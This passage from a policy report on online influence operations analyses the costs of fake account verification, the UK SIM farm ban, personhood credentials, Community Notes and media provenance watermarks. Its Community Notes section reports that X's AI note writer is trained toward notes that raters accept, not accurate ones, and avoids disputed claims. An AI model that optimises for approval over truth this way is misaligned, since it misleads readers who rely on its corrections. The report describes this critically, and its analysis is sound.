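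### What 1,000 accounts cost

Verifying 1,000 accounts costs $100 at $0.10 each and $1,020 at WhatsApp's average of $1.02. A 15 percent rise before an election adds $153 to the WhatsApp total, which may help to reveal an operation but won't deter one.

These figures assume that every attempt works. When the Cambridge team tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large provider's numbers worked 21 percent of the time and another's more than 90 percent. The University of Cambridge puts much of the gap down to the type of number. Virtual numbers are cheap, but many platforms have learned to recognise and block them, while a physical SIM card looks like an ordinary customer's. If the buyer pays for every attempt, the cost is

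number of accounts × price ÷ success rate

The table applies the two Facebook success rates to both prices. Rates on other platforms may differ.

| Price per attempt | All attempts work | 90% work | 21% work |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $100 | $111 | $476 |
| $1.02 | $1,020 | $1,133 | $4,857 |

The operator then has to keep the accounts running by disguising their internet connections and posting often enough to look normal. AI has cut the cost of this work much more than the price of a phone number. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the study's leaders, says bots can now adapt their messages to seem more human. An earlier study found 1,140 accounts on X using generative AI to hold automated conversations.

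Platforms also delete fake accounts, which the operator must then replace. An older test for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence suggests that replacing them used to cost little. Bay and Fredheim spent €300 on about 54,000 fake comments, likes, views and followers across four platforms, and four in five were still online four weeks later.

A new account also has no audience, but vendors sell fake views and comments. In 2022, around €10 bought 90,000 views or 200 comments. At that price, the 850,000 views reported for the false accusation against James Talarico would have cost about €94, though nobody has shown that any of them were bought.

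Fake accounts can still help a claim reach real people. About 15 marketing bots shared the Talarico post before larger accounts picked it up. Verifying 15 accounts on X costs about $1.50, and would cost only $74 at Japanese prices. Higher prices would therefore hinder operations that need thousands of accounts more than those that need only a few to start spreading a post.

Illicit account registration is a small trade. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that it brought in between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year as of 2022. Even the top of that range is less than advertisers spent showing AI-made ads in the 2026 midterms.

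### SIM rules and the UK ban

The Cambridge researchers see phone numbers as a choke point, since every fake account needs one. The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April, and its ban on SIM farms took effect six months later. Jackson (2026), in *Vodafone UK and NCA help police smash criminal SIM farm networks*, describes SIM farms as devices that can use five or more SIM cards at once or in turn.

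The law makes it an offence for people to supply or possess a SIM farm unless they have a good reason or carried out adequate checks, according to the Home Office's *Measures Impacting on Business*. The penalty is a fine, which is unlimited in England and Wales and up to £5,000 in Scotland and Northern Ireland. Some businesses have lawful uses for these devices, and the Home Office's *Possession and supply of SIM farms* (2026) gives police and the public guidance on them.

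The ban was aimed mainly at fraud. As it took effect, Jackson reported on an investigation that led to eight arrests and the recovery of more than a million stolen card details, which criminals had collected with fake messages. Mobile News' *Ofcom orders tougher anti-scam measures for UK mobile operators* reports that Ofcom, the telecoms regulator, has also told networks to limit how many texts a pay-as-you-go SIM card can send. That limit hinders mass texting but does little to stop fake accounts, because the card only has to receive one short message for each account.

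The index offers a way to test whether the ban works, because prices for UK numbers should rise if supply shrinks. This is useful because the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Crime and policing bill opinion* (2025), an official review, rated the government's own monitoring and evaluation plans "very weak".

The ban's effect may be modest because vendors can spread the cost of one SIM card over accounts on hundreds of platforms. If the ban added $10 to the cost of obtaining and hiding a card, and the vendor sold 200 verifications from it, the vendor would need to charge only 5 cents more for each.

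Buyers can also switch to numbers from another country. Russia banned registering accounts for third parties, and vendors stopped selling Russian verifications in September 2025, but those operating from Russia kept selling verifications with numbers from other countries. A national rule therefore gives more protection on WhatsApp and Telegram, where a foreign number is visible, than on platforms that hide it.

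Stricter identity checks on SIM card buyers might raise prices more, as they seem to have done in Japan and Australia. They would also make it harder for a whistleblower to get a phone number that the state can't trace.

### Country labels and paid accounts

Platforms could show every account's country of origin, as X has begun to do. The Cambridge team suggests such labels for transparency. If the label depended on the phone number, operators would also have to buy numbers from the country they pretend to come from. Numbers for 1,000 fake American accounts would then cost $260 at American prices instead of $80 at Russian ones. Many vendors already sell ways around the labels, so the gain may be small. A correct label would still give readers useful information about an account presented as a Texan voter's.

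Charging for accounts has a larger effect on costs. Elon Musk said that one reason for introducing a paid subscription on Twitter, now X, was to fight bots. At a hypothetical fee of $5 a month, 1,000 accounts would cost $60,000 a year. If users have to pay again after each ban, they also lose money when they are banned.

Friedman and Resnick considered entry fees as a way to make newcomers trustworthy and found that the fees keep out people for whom joining is worth less than the fee. Adler and colleagues similarly object that fees fall hardest on poorer users but don't stop the most profitable abuse. A fraudster who makes $500 from each account will still pay a $60 fee. A government may pay far more, as Russia did when it spent nearly $10 million on Tenet Media.

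### How a credential can show that someone is one person

Ford and Strauss argued in 2008 that the trouble with online identities is their disposability, not their anonymity. They proposed "pseudonym parties", where people turn up in person and each receives one online persona. If all the parties take place at the same time, nobody can attend two. This satisfies Douceur's requirement for simultaneous tests, using a resource that is almost equally distributed, since everyone has one body.

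Friedman and Resnick had already suggested a cryptographic version, which they called a once-in-a-lifetime identifier. Each person would get a single anonymous name for each community. In their model, people using these names cooperate as much as they would under their real ones, so newcomers no longer have to accept poor treatment until they build a reputation.

Adler and colleagues, several of whom worked for OpenAI or Microsoft, revived the idea as the personhood credential. In one common design it works like this:

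1. A person gives an issuer, such as a government office, evidence that depends on the physical world. It could be a passport or a visit in person.
2. The issuer checks that it hasn't already given this person a credential.
3. The person's phone creates a long secret number, k. The issuer signs it digitally without seeing it, so the issuer can't later recognise it.
4. When the person joins a website, the phone combines k with the site's name, s, to produce a pseudonym, H(k, s). H is a one-way function, meaning that the result is easy to calculate but doesn't reveal k.
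5. The phone sends the site the pseudonym and a zero-knowledge proof. This is a mathematical proof that the pseudonym comes from a number the issuer signed, and it reveals nothing else about that number.
6. The site checks whether it has seen the pseudonym before. If it has, it refuses to open another account.

Suppose H produces "7F3" for a user on one site and "C91" on another. If the user tries to join the first site again, H produces "7F3" again, so the site detects the duplicate or recognises someone it has banned. The two sites can't tell that "7F3" and "C91" belong to the same person, even if they compare records with each other and the issuer. Real pseudonyms are much longer, so two people won't get the same one by chance.

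Adler and colleagues want several issuers, each of which gives a person at most one credential. If a site accepts credentials from four issuers and allows one account per credential, a person could open up to four accounts there. An operation with 1,000 accounts on the site would then need at least 250 people. Having several issuers also lets users choose whom to trust and keep some separate identities.

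The proposal relies on AI being unable to pass as a person offline or break strong cryptography, as was the case in 2024. AI has since become good enough at mathematics to find weaknesses in some cryptographic methods, so issuers would need a way to replace theirs quickly. Other checks are less reliable. AI can solve the puzzles that websites use to exclude bots, and it can fake a selfie with a driving licence.

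Adoption of personhood credentials was limited when Adler and colleagues wrote about them. They pointed to a "Person Credential" in British Columbia, the European Union's work on digital wallets, and Worldcoin, a private project that scans people's irises. Some governments had restricted Worldcoin because of how it collected data. There is little public evidence that any large social network required a personhood credential by late 2026.

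Governments have given more attention to checking users' ages. In October 2026 Ofcom set out how it will define "highly effective" age checks for the UK's ban on social media for under-16s (Jackson, 2026, *Ofcom sets out "highly effective" UK age checks for Under 16s*). Such checks can keep a child from opening an account without limiting how many accounts an adult opens.

### Rented and stolen credentials

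A credential shows that a person enrolled, but somebody else may be using it. Adler and colleagues expect that if sites set no limits, "authentication farms" will appear, where people verify accounts and hand them over to bots. Workers already sell similar services. Héder (2018), in *A black market for upvotes and likes*, counted more than 1.8 million tasks in 7,426 campaigns in one year on a website for small paid jobs. Nearly 90 percent involved online promotion, and some campaigns paid people to create accounts in bulk.

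A rented credential would cost more than a phone code because its owner can't use it to return to the site if the account is banned. That risk deters people who value their own account, but someone who never uses the site loses nothing by renting. At a hypothetical price of $20 each, 200 times the price of phone verification on X, 1,000 rented credentials would cost $20,000, which a government could still afford. Credentials for the 15 accounts behind the Talarico post would cost $300.

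Theft of a credential does more harm to the owner than renting it out, because the owner might lose access to a site over what the thief posted. Expiry dates and regular checks limit how long a thief or renter can use a credential. But an issuer that replaces stolen credentials has to keep some record of who enrolled, and that record is a privacy risk.

### People whom credentials could shut out or expose

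About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to figures that Adler and colleagues cite. Credentials based on government records would exclude these people at first, and refugees would find it especially hard to get or keep a credential. Issuers could accept other evidence, and sites could make verification optional. Readers might then distrust unverified users, which would bring back Friedman and Resnick's problem for honest people who can't get a credential.

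The cryptography behind these credentials protects dissidents better than a passport check does, but it doesn't hide their internet address or browser details, which can still identify them. A dissident limited to one account on a site also can't keep political posts separate from posts about work or family, so one careless remark could identify the author of all of them. Allowing a few accounts per credential would reduce this risk but would also give manipulators a few more accounts.

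People may also stay silent because they don't believe the promise of anonymity. A hostile government could refuse credentials to its critics, then dismiss their unverified posts as the work of bots.

### Issuers that cheat

Douceur's result means that somebody has to be trusted, so any credential system gives its issuers power. An issuer could secretly create credentials for people who don't exist. The privacy protections would make this hard for a website to detect, because the false credentials would look exactly like real ones. A government that runs influence operations would have a motive to do this, and a site that rejected that government's credentials would also turn away its honest citizens.

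Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits, public technical details and a choice of issuers. With several issuers, users do not depend on any one of them, but a website has more institutions to vet, and one corrupt issuer can supply as many false accounts as the site will accept.

### Real people who lie

A personhood credential doesn't show whether a post is true. A user can also verify an account honestly and let an AI system write everything on it. Adler and colleagues accept both points and argue that credentials help by limiting scale, because a liar with one account can't create a crowd of fake supporters. A ban also lasts longer, so a liar has more to lose by being caught.

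That would hurt the operators of bot networks much more than sponsors who hire people with an established following. The influencers who posted Urban Legend's links already had real followers and didn't need fake ones. Most could presumably get a credential in their own names, and a badge confirming they were real might even make their paid posts more convincing.

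## Community Notes, a system that rates corrections

A verified person can still post a falsehood. If users vote on whether it is false, the result may only show which side has more voters. Community Notes, a programme on X, tries to avoid this. Users write short corrections and rate each other's, and X shows a correction under a post only when people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Researchers call this method bridging-based ranking.

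X, then called Twitter, started Community Notes in January 2021 as a pilot named Birdwatch. Many of the current figures come from Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. They work on the programme at SpaceXAI, the company behind X, so they have an interest in its success. But X publishes the notes and ratings for others to check.

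### From proposal to display

Contributors must have used X for at least six months, with a verified phone number and a clean record, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026). The phone check alone would do little against Sybil attacks, since verifying an account on X costs about ten cents, but the waiting period forces an attacker to plan ahead. A note then goes through these steps:

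1. A contributor proposes a note on a post.
2. Other contributors rate the note Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful.
3. An algorithm scores the note from those ratings. In practice, a note needs about 10 ratings before X will show it and about 5 before X will mark it Not Helpful.
4. A note that passes waits at least 30 minutes for more ratings. If a second model predicts that the note will lose its Helpful status, it can hold the note back for up to 180 minutes, according to documentation that Community Notes updated in March 2025.
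5. The note appears under the post for everyone. People can go on rating it, and it disappears if its score falls too far.

X says on its help page that it won't label or remove a post with a note unless the post breaks X's rules. It also says that its staff can't edit notes.

### How contributors gain and lose influence

Under rules Twitter announced in 2022, new contributors start with a score of zero and must reach five by reliably rating other people's notes before they can write their own. Contributors who repeatedly write notes that end up Not Helpful can temporarily lose the ability to write more.

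A separate score decides whose ratings count. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, in a version from 2024, defines it as

(s − 10h) / t

Here t is the number of a person's qualifying ratings, s is how many of those matched the note's final status, and h is how many notes the person rated Helpful that other raters overwhelmingly considered abusive. A rating qualifies only if the person made it before the note received a status, so nobody can build a score by copying known results.

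The algorithm scores notes twice, and the second round counts ratings only from people who score at least 0.66. Someone with 40 qualifying ratings, 30 of them matching, scores 0.75. Approving one abusive note cuts that to 0.5, which excludes their ratings from the second round. Writers must also earn roughly five Helpful notes for each Not Helpful one for their own ratings to count, and deleting a bad note doesn't remove it from their record.

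Community Notes is a reputation system for people who correct others. It rewards them for anticipating what a broad group will accept, which rewards accuracy only if the notes that opponents agree on are the accurate ones.

### Why a majority isn't enough

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the core model. It predicts each rating, where 1 is Helpful and 0 is Not Helpful, as

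predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + (fᵤ × fₙ)

The overall mean is μ, the rater's leniency is iᵤ and the note's helpfulness is iₙ. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint by the note's viewpoint, so it raises the prediction when the two have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs.

The algorithm infers these viewpoints from people's ratings by finding the values that best reproduce those ratings. On X, the resulting scale closely follows the political left and right. The fitting method penalises large values for leniency and helpfulness five times as heavily as large values for viewpoint. It therefore attributes approval to shared viewpoint where it can, and only the rest to the note's helpfulness.

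This example uses invented numbers and leaves out the penalties. Two notes have ten raters each. Left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-leaning raters +1, everyone is equally lenient (iᵤ = 0), and the overall mean is 0.3.

| | Left-leaning raters who approve | Right-leaning raters who approve | Overall approval | Note's viewpoint | Note's helpfulness | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
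| Note A | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 80% | −0.5 | 0.2 | No |
| Note B | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |

For Note A, the model predicts 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for a left-leaning rater and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for a right-leaning one, which matches their actual ratings. It predicts 0.5 for a rater in the middle. For Note B, it predicts 0.8 for everyone. Hundreds more approvals from the left would not help Note A, because the model already predicts them.

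In the 2022 version, X showed notes that scored at least 0.40 and marked those that scored −0.08 or below Not Helpful. Notes with scores in between needed more ratings. The score is no longer the only criterion. Community Notes (2025) describes several versions of the model that run side by side for different regions and topics, and a stricter standard for notes that an unexpected set of raters calls incorrect. X can also mark a note Not Helpful if raters on both sides mostly reject it.

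### Effects on belief and sharing

Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, tested the method in surveys that showed users misleading tweets with or without a note. In December 2021, notes chosen by bridging made people 41 percent less likely to agree with a tweet's claim, compared with 22 percent for notes chosen by an 84 percent supermajority. The 41 percent figure probably overstates the effect, because the researchers used that survey to choose between algorithms. In a new survey in April 2022, the reduction was 26 percent, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans.

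The researchers found no significant effect from the notes, however, when the question was whether the tweet was accurate. They suspect that some people accept that a specific claim is wrong but still feel that the tweet expresses a larger truth. Similarly, in the experiments on accusations, corrections changed beliefs about the facts more than opinions of the accused.

Twitter also ran a live test in which it randomly chose who saw notes. People who saw a note on a post were 25 to 34 percent less likely to like or retweet it.

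Later research outside the company also suggests that posts spread less once they have a note. In a 2025 *PNAS* paper, Isaac Slaughter and colleagues compared each post with a synthetic control, an estimate of how it would have spread without its note. Miller and colleagues summarise the result as a 46 percent drop in reposts after a note is attached. They also cite a 2024 study by Yuwei Chuai and colleagues that found a 62 percent reduction in spread.

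Yet *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) found that the programme's expansion had not reduced engagement with misleading tweets. It compared total retweets and likes before and after the expansion, rather than tracking each tweet before and after its note. Both results can be right if most sharing happens before the note arrives, and the study suggests that delay is a likely reason it found no reduction.

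### The cost of arriving late

Let b be the share of a post's reposts that would have happened before the note appears. If a note prevents 46 percent of the later ones, the reduction over the post's whole life is

0.46 × (1 − b)

A note that appears after a fifth of the reposts prevents 37 percent of the total. One that appears after half prevents 23 percent, and one that appears after nine-tenths prevents less than 5 percent. These timings are hypothetical, and the effect may vary by stage, but writing a note better can't make up for publishing it late.

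X's rules cause some of the delay. The 30-minute wait stops notes from flickering on and off, which would confuse readers, but a false post can spread widely in that time. People who saw the post early may never see the note. In July 2026 X was working on alerts for anyone who had liked, replied to or reposted a post that later received a note, according to *X could soon alert you when a post you liked or reposted* (Mehrotra, 2026). The alerts would reach people who helped to spread the post but not those who only read it.

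Most proposed notes never appear. Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard* puts the visible share at 10.9 percent. Some of the rest are wrong, unnecessary or duplicates, so the ideal figure is well below 100 percent. Many others get too few ratings. In June 2026, 54 percent of the notes still waiting for a verdict had fewer than 10 ratings, so they had almost no chance of appearing, whatever those ratings were.

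In an October 2026 study, NewsGuard found that Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1 percent of the false midterm election posts examined, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). X's owner, Elon Musk, had promoted some of the unflagged claims. NewsGuard's figure doesn't show how many posts went unflagged because raters disagreed and how many because nobody wrote or rated a note in time.

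### AI writes half of the notes that appear

Since September 2025, anyone who meets X's conditions has been able to run software that proposes notes. People still rate the notes, and the rating form labels the software's notes as AI-generated.

Before contributors see any notes from a new AI writer, X checks its last 50 trial notes for working links, abusive language and signs of opinion. After that, the writer's daily limit depends on its hit rate, which is the number of Helpful notes minus the number of Not Helpful ones, divided by all notes that had a fair chance of a verdict. If 15 of 100 such notes are Helpful and 5 are Not Helpful, the rate is 10 percent and the writer may submit 50 notes a day. At 20 percent, the limit is 500. If at least eight of the writer's last ten notes with a verdict were Not Helpful, the limit falls to two. The operator of a good AI writer therefore has a high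 daily limit to lose, unlike the owner of a disposable account.

The share of notes written by AI grew quickly. Soon after the launch, the Tow Center at Columbia University identified eight AI accounts that wrote 5 to 10 percent of the notes visible each day, according to Columbia Journalism Review. By June 2026, a single system, SpaceXAI's own Community Writer, produced 52 percent of the notes that appeared. The number of notes shown each day rose by 86 percent in about a year.

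The best outside test suggests that people like AI notes. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X showed 13 percent of the AI notes and 18 percent of the human ones. But X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so the AI notes came later and got fewer ratings, and the algorithm gives lower scores to notes with few ratings.

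Li and Bakker therefore analysed the 108,169 individual ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, raters in the political centre scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher. The advantage was similar on the left but only about 0.01 on the right. When the researchers recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes still scored higher, at 0.21 to 0.18. These ratings measure whether people found a note helpful, not whether it was true. The AI writer had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, where there may be no authoritative source to look up.

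AI has thus made corrections easy to write, as it did false claims, and the shortage is now of raters. X had about 1.3 million contributors in November 2025, but *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) found that the number of active contributors and the volume of ratings had been roughly flat for two years. Far fewer people write notes. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, counted 30,000 to 40,000 writers a month in 2024 and found that the number fell for most of 2025. In 2024, the top 1 percent of writers produced almost a third of all helpful notes.

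The Community Writer is designed to save raters' time. It skips posts that seem unlikely to get a successful note and deletes its own notes when early ratings are bad, sometimes after only three ratings. It produced 52 percent of the visible notes using 22 percent of all ratings, which is almost four times as many visible notes per rating as everyone else.

That efficiency gives the software a reason not to write accurate notes on bitterly disputed claims, since those notes are likely to fail. In the largest list of candidate posts, the first filter discarded about a quarter of the posts where a human note eventually succeeded. SpaceXAI also trained one of its writing models on what raters had found helpful, which teaches it to write notes that raters will accept and only indirectly to write accurate ones.

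Critics worry about who controls the programme. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, points out that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate it. Indicator argued earlier in the year that power meant for users was passing to a tiny group of bot operators. Keith Coleman, the X executive in charge, replied that "people clearly value notes from AI". Human raters can reject a bad note from X's software, but they can't rate a note it doesn't write. Other writers can fill the gap, and in June 30 percent of posts with a visible note had no AI proposal.

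### One side can block a note

Bridging makes it much easier for one side to block a note than to push one through. In the example above, suppose a campaign turns right-leaning raters against Note B, and their approval falls from 80 to 40 percent. The prediction for a rater in the middle falls to 0.6 and the note's score to 0.3, so X hides it. Left-leaning raters could get it shown only by approving it unanimously, which would raise the score to exactly 0.40, and even that wouldn't be enough if right-leaning approval fell below 40 percent.

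Columbia Journalism Review reports that a Telegram channel called Shadow of Ezra asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to mark down a note on an unsupported claim about Jacqueline Kennedy. The note had become visible after about three hours and lost its Helpful status about a day later. The Tow Center found at least 20 more appeals like it, from this channel and one other. Notes also lose their status for ordinary reasons, so the timing doesn't prove that the campaign worked.

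X ignores ratings from people who often rate against the eventual result, and since March 2025 the model that delays notes has also checked for sudden bursts of ratings. These measures offer some protection, but neither would stop a patient group that rates sensibly most of the time and manipulates ratings only on the notes it cares about. A group whose accounts had built up rating records on both sides could even get a false note displayed.

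### Meta's version

Meta stopped paying independent fact-checkers in the United States in 2025 and introduced its own Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Like the original system, Meta's version requires agreement between people who usually rate differently. Contributors must link to a source, and if enough of them agree on a note, Meta also adds it to identical or nearly identical posts. This could help against campaigns that copy a false claim across many accounts.

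Meta says in *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025) that contributors can't add notes to advertisements. A campaign could therefore pay to show a misleading video to millions of people on Facebook without risking a note, even though the same video could get one as an unpaid post.

Meta's version is also harder to check because, as Indicator points out, neither Meta nor TikTok has matched X's open data. The Oversight Board, the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, advised against introducing notes in countries in crisis or prolonged conflict. It feared that armed groups or governments would manipulate the ratings, and that notes would arrive too late to prevent violence.

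### Trust across parties, and silence where they disagree

Supporters of Community Notes have good evidence that political opponents can agree on a correction. In the December 2021 survey, the share of Republicans who found the chosen notes helpful was about 10 percentage points higher with bridging than with simpler methods, and the share of Democrats was about 3 points higher. Miller and colleagues cite research in which people trusted notes tailored to a post more than generic misinformation flags. That trust matters because about 70 percent of Republicans in a 2019 survey thought that fact-checkers favoured one side.

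The notes that appear also seem to be accurate. In a 2024 study, also cited by Miller and colleagues, Matthew Allen and colleagues judged 97 percent of the notes they examined about Covid-19 vaccines entirely accurate. Vaccines have an unusually large scientific literature, so notes on a breaking political story may be less accurate.

The requirement that makes visible notes trustworthy also keeps some true notes hidden. In the example, a note that every left-leaning rater approves still needs approval from 40 percent of right-leaning raters. Wojcik and colleagues warned that in an extreme case the system might work well only on trivial topics, though they had seen good notes on politics and health. This problem is most serious when one party's supporters reject a well-established fact, such as an election result. A reader who sees no note can't tell whether the post is true, nobody checked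 it, or the raters disagreed.

Notes also depend on the fact-checkers they sometimes replace. In *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025), Nadav Borenstein and colleagues found that notes on claims already documented as misleading were twice as likely to cite fact-checking sources as other sources. The best source for a note about the Talarico video, for instance, would have been Lead Stories' interview with the real former pupil. If platforms stop paying for that kind of work, notes may have less to cite.

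### No lasting mark on the account that lied

Community Notes keeps a record of the people who write and rate corrections, but readers see no comparable record of the accounts that needed correcting. Each note applies to one post, so the next false post from the same account has no note until contributors write and rate a new one.

A note may still have consequences for the poster. The 2024 study by Chuai and colleagues found that notes roughly doubled the odds that users would delete a misleading post. But Borenstein and colleagues mention a study in which accounts gained followers and engagement after a note. Notes raise the chance of exposure (p in the first section) but may leave the loss (L) small.

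The necessary data already exist, since the Community Writer looks at how often an account has received notes when it decides which posts to check. X could show readers a similar figure, but a simple count would be unfair because posts with more views are more likely to attract a note. A fairer record would compare accounts with similar audiences and count only notes that kept their Helpful status.

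Rating whole news sources comes closer to this. Wojcik and colleagues cite experiments in which ordinary people from both parties agreed about the quality of news sources, even when told that their ratings might influence what social media users saw. A source rating also applies to a new article from the moment it appears, so readers can see it before they take in a claim, when a source's record matters most.

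But a rating describes a source's average conduct, so it can mislead readers when a reliable outlet makes a mistake or an unreliable one gets a story right. It is also of little use for a month-old X account or a newly created site. Treating every unrated source as suspect would help, but honest new outlets would then be distrusted until they proved themselves, as Friedman and Resnick described.

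## Content Credentials and watermarks as proof of where media comes from

A news outlet's good track record helps readers only if they can tell that a picture came from that outlet, but anyone can put a news agency's logo on a fake photograph. Content Credentials are meant to solve this problem by attaching a signed record to a photograph, video, sound recording or document of where it came from and how people have changed it.

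Six companies, including Microsoft, Adobe and the BBC, teamed up in 2021 to develop the Content Credentials standard, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) now oversees it. The coalition had more than 6,000 members and affiliates in early 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID*. AI companies also watermark their models' output in a way that people don't notice but software can detect.

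### One photograph from camera to reader

Suppose a newspaper photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a Pixel 10. The phone's camera uses a security chip to help add Content Credentials to the picture (Google, 2025).

The phone first calculates a hash of the picture, a short code derived from the file. One common method, SHA-256, produces 256 binary digits whatever the file's size. The same file always gives the same code, but changing a single pixel gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second picture with the same code.

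The phone puts the hash in a record called a manifest, along with details such as when it took the picture, and signs the manifest. A digital signature depends on two linked numbers called keys. The phone creates the signature with a private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but that key can't be used to create signatures. A certificate from an approved authority identifies the owner of the keys. C2PA (2025) uses X.509 certificates, which websites also use to prove their identity to browsers.

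At the newspaper, an editor opens the picture, and the editing software checks the phone's manifest. The editor then crops and brightens the picture, so the phone's hash no longer matches. The software writes a second manifest that lists the edits, includes the phone's manifest and has a hash of the new version, and signs it with its own key. The finished file doesn't contain the original pixels, so later viewers can't check the phone's hash themselves. They rely on the software's signed statement that the phone's manifest was valid when the editor opened the picture.

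If the editor had used an older program, the crop would not appear in the list of edits. C2PA allows such gaps because it treats whoever signs the next version as vouching for any unrecorded changes too.

The newspaper then posts the picture on a social media platform, which may show the record, hide it or remove it. If the record survives, a reader's app can recalculate the hash, check the signatures and check whether the signers are on a list of trusted signers. The reader may learn that the picture came from a Pixel 10 and that someone cropped it.

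The record doesn't have to name anybody. A device or program usually signs it, so a Pixel phone's signature means Google vouches that one of its phones made the file. A newspaper can vouch for the picture itself by adding its identity through an extension to the standard. Without that step, a propagandist and a reporter who both use Pixels get the same valid signature.

### What happens when something goes wrong

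If someone changes one pixel without updating the record, the hashes stop matching and the app reports a problem. The mismatch doesn't show whether the change matters, because slightly compressing the picture causes the same failure as replacing a face.

If someone removes the whole record, an ordinary picture remains. C2PA therefore recommends adding a watermark or storing a fingerprint, a code based on how the picture looks. An app can use either to find a copy of the record online, if somebody stored one and the app is set up to search where it's stored.

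A trusted signer who lies or a trusted device with a fault is harder to catch, because the hashes match and the signature is valid. In September 2025, Nikon suspended its credentials service after a photographer showed that its Z6III camera could sign a picture it had not captured. Nikon revoked the certificates it had issued for that model, including those of photographers who had done nothing wrong.

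C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification explains that trusted time-stamps can show whether a device signed a file while its certificate was valid. But if the device has a fault, time-stamps can't separate the genuine pictures from the fake ones it signed before anyone discovered the fault.

### Watermarks in AI-made pictures and text

SynthID, which Google DeepMind introduced in August 2023, makes small changes to an AI-made image that people can't see but a detector can recognise. Because the mark is part of the image, it can survive some edits and the loss of the attached record. It usually provides much less information than a full record, although, according to heise online's *Finally uniform AI labeling?*, a watermark's identifier may help to recover lost metadata (the descriptive information stored with a file).

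A watermark can identify media only from generators that apply it. In a NewsGuard test of whether Google's Gemini chatbot could recognise AI-made media, Gemini identified all five images from Google's own generator but did poorly on videos from OpenAI's Sora. A picture without Google's SynthID watermark could be a real photograph or could come from another company's model.

A text watermark has to be in the choice of words, because text has no pixels to adjust. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of Google's method. A language model often has several words that fit equally well, such as "overcast" and "grey", and normally a random number determines which one it uses. With the watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine the choice instead. The text reads the same, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices follow the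 pattern it produces.

Watermarks are easier to detect in longer passages. Suppose, as a simplification, that a passage has 100 places where the model used the key to choose between two equally good words. Text written without the key would match the words the key selects about 50 times, give or take 5, while text from the model would match all 100. If an editor rewrites 40 of those places, about 20 of the new words will match by luck, for a total of 80, which is still far too high to be chance. But in a passage with only six such places, unmarked text would match all six once in 64 times, which is too often for a match to justify accusing anyone of using AI. Real word choices are seldom this evenly balanced, so a detector needs more text than the example suggests.

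This limits the method's use against the operations in this report, whose social media posts are often only a sentence or two long. The drafters of the European Union's code of practice discussed a threshold with major AI companies and set it at 200 tokens, or about 150 words, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026). Factual passages are also harder to watermark because they allow less choice of words.

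The watermark can also mislead readers about who wrote a text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude only to tidy or translate their own drafts could produce documents that carry an AI mark. Anthropic expects light proofreading to leave too few of Claude's words for detection, but a translation carries the watermark because Claude chooses every word. The watermark therefore doesn't show whether a statement is true, since it would appear on an accurate statement that a ministry drafted by hand and translated with Claude but not on a lie that someone typed.

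### How widely companies use them

According to PPC Land, Google had marked more than 10 billion items with its SynthID watermark by May 2025. A year later, it reported over 100 billion images and videos, plus 60,000 years of audio. People had used the Gemini app to check for the watermark 50 million times, or about once for every 2,000 marked images and videos. Few people check a picture for themselves, so the watermark's usefulness depends largely on platforms showing them the result.

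In May 2026 OpenAI added SynthID to its images alongside Content Credentials and previewed a public tool for checking files. The chipmaker NVIDIA, the voice company ElevenLabs and the South Korean technology company Kakao had also adopted SynthID. In July, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) added Apple to Google's list of partners.

Checking remains patchy, however. In August 2026 Indicator looked for detectors from 13 companies, found them for only six, and fooled five of those six.

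Cameras have been slower to adopt credentials than AI generators have. Sony and Nikon belong to the coalition, but most people take pictures with phones. In May 2026, Google announced that it would extend credentials to video from the Pixel 8, 9 and 10, according to TechSpot's *Google is making AI images easier to create*. By October, Apple was also engaging with efforts to authenticate media, according to PetaPixel's *Apple, Content Authenticity, and the War to Prove What's Real* (2026). Apple's participation matters because so many people take pictures with iPhones.

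### Whether platforms keep the record

In October 2025 The Washington Post made a video with Sora, confirmed that it carried Content Credentials and uploaded it to eight social media platforms. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was "altered or synthetic", and viewers had to open the video's description to see the disclosure.

Indicator ran a larger test the same month. It published 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on five platforms. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of the posts, or 33 percent. Google and Meta often failed to label media from their own generators. Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos for *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, published in March 2026.

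| Platform | Share of AI-made posts labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | about 50% |
| TikTok | about 33% |
| Instagram | 14% |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. Pinterest, the best performer in the first audit, had labelled 55 percent then.

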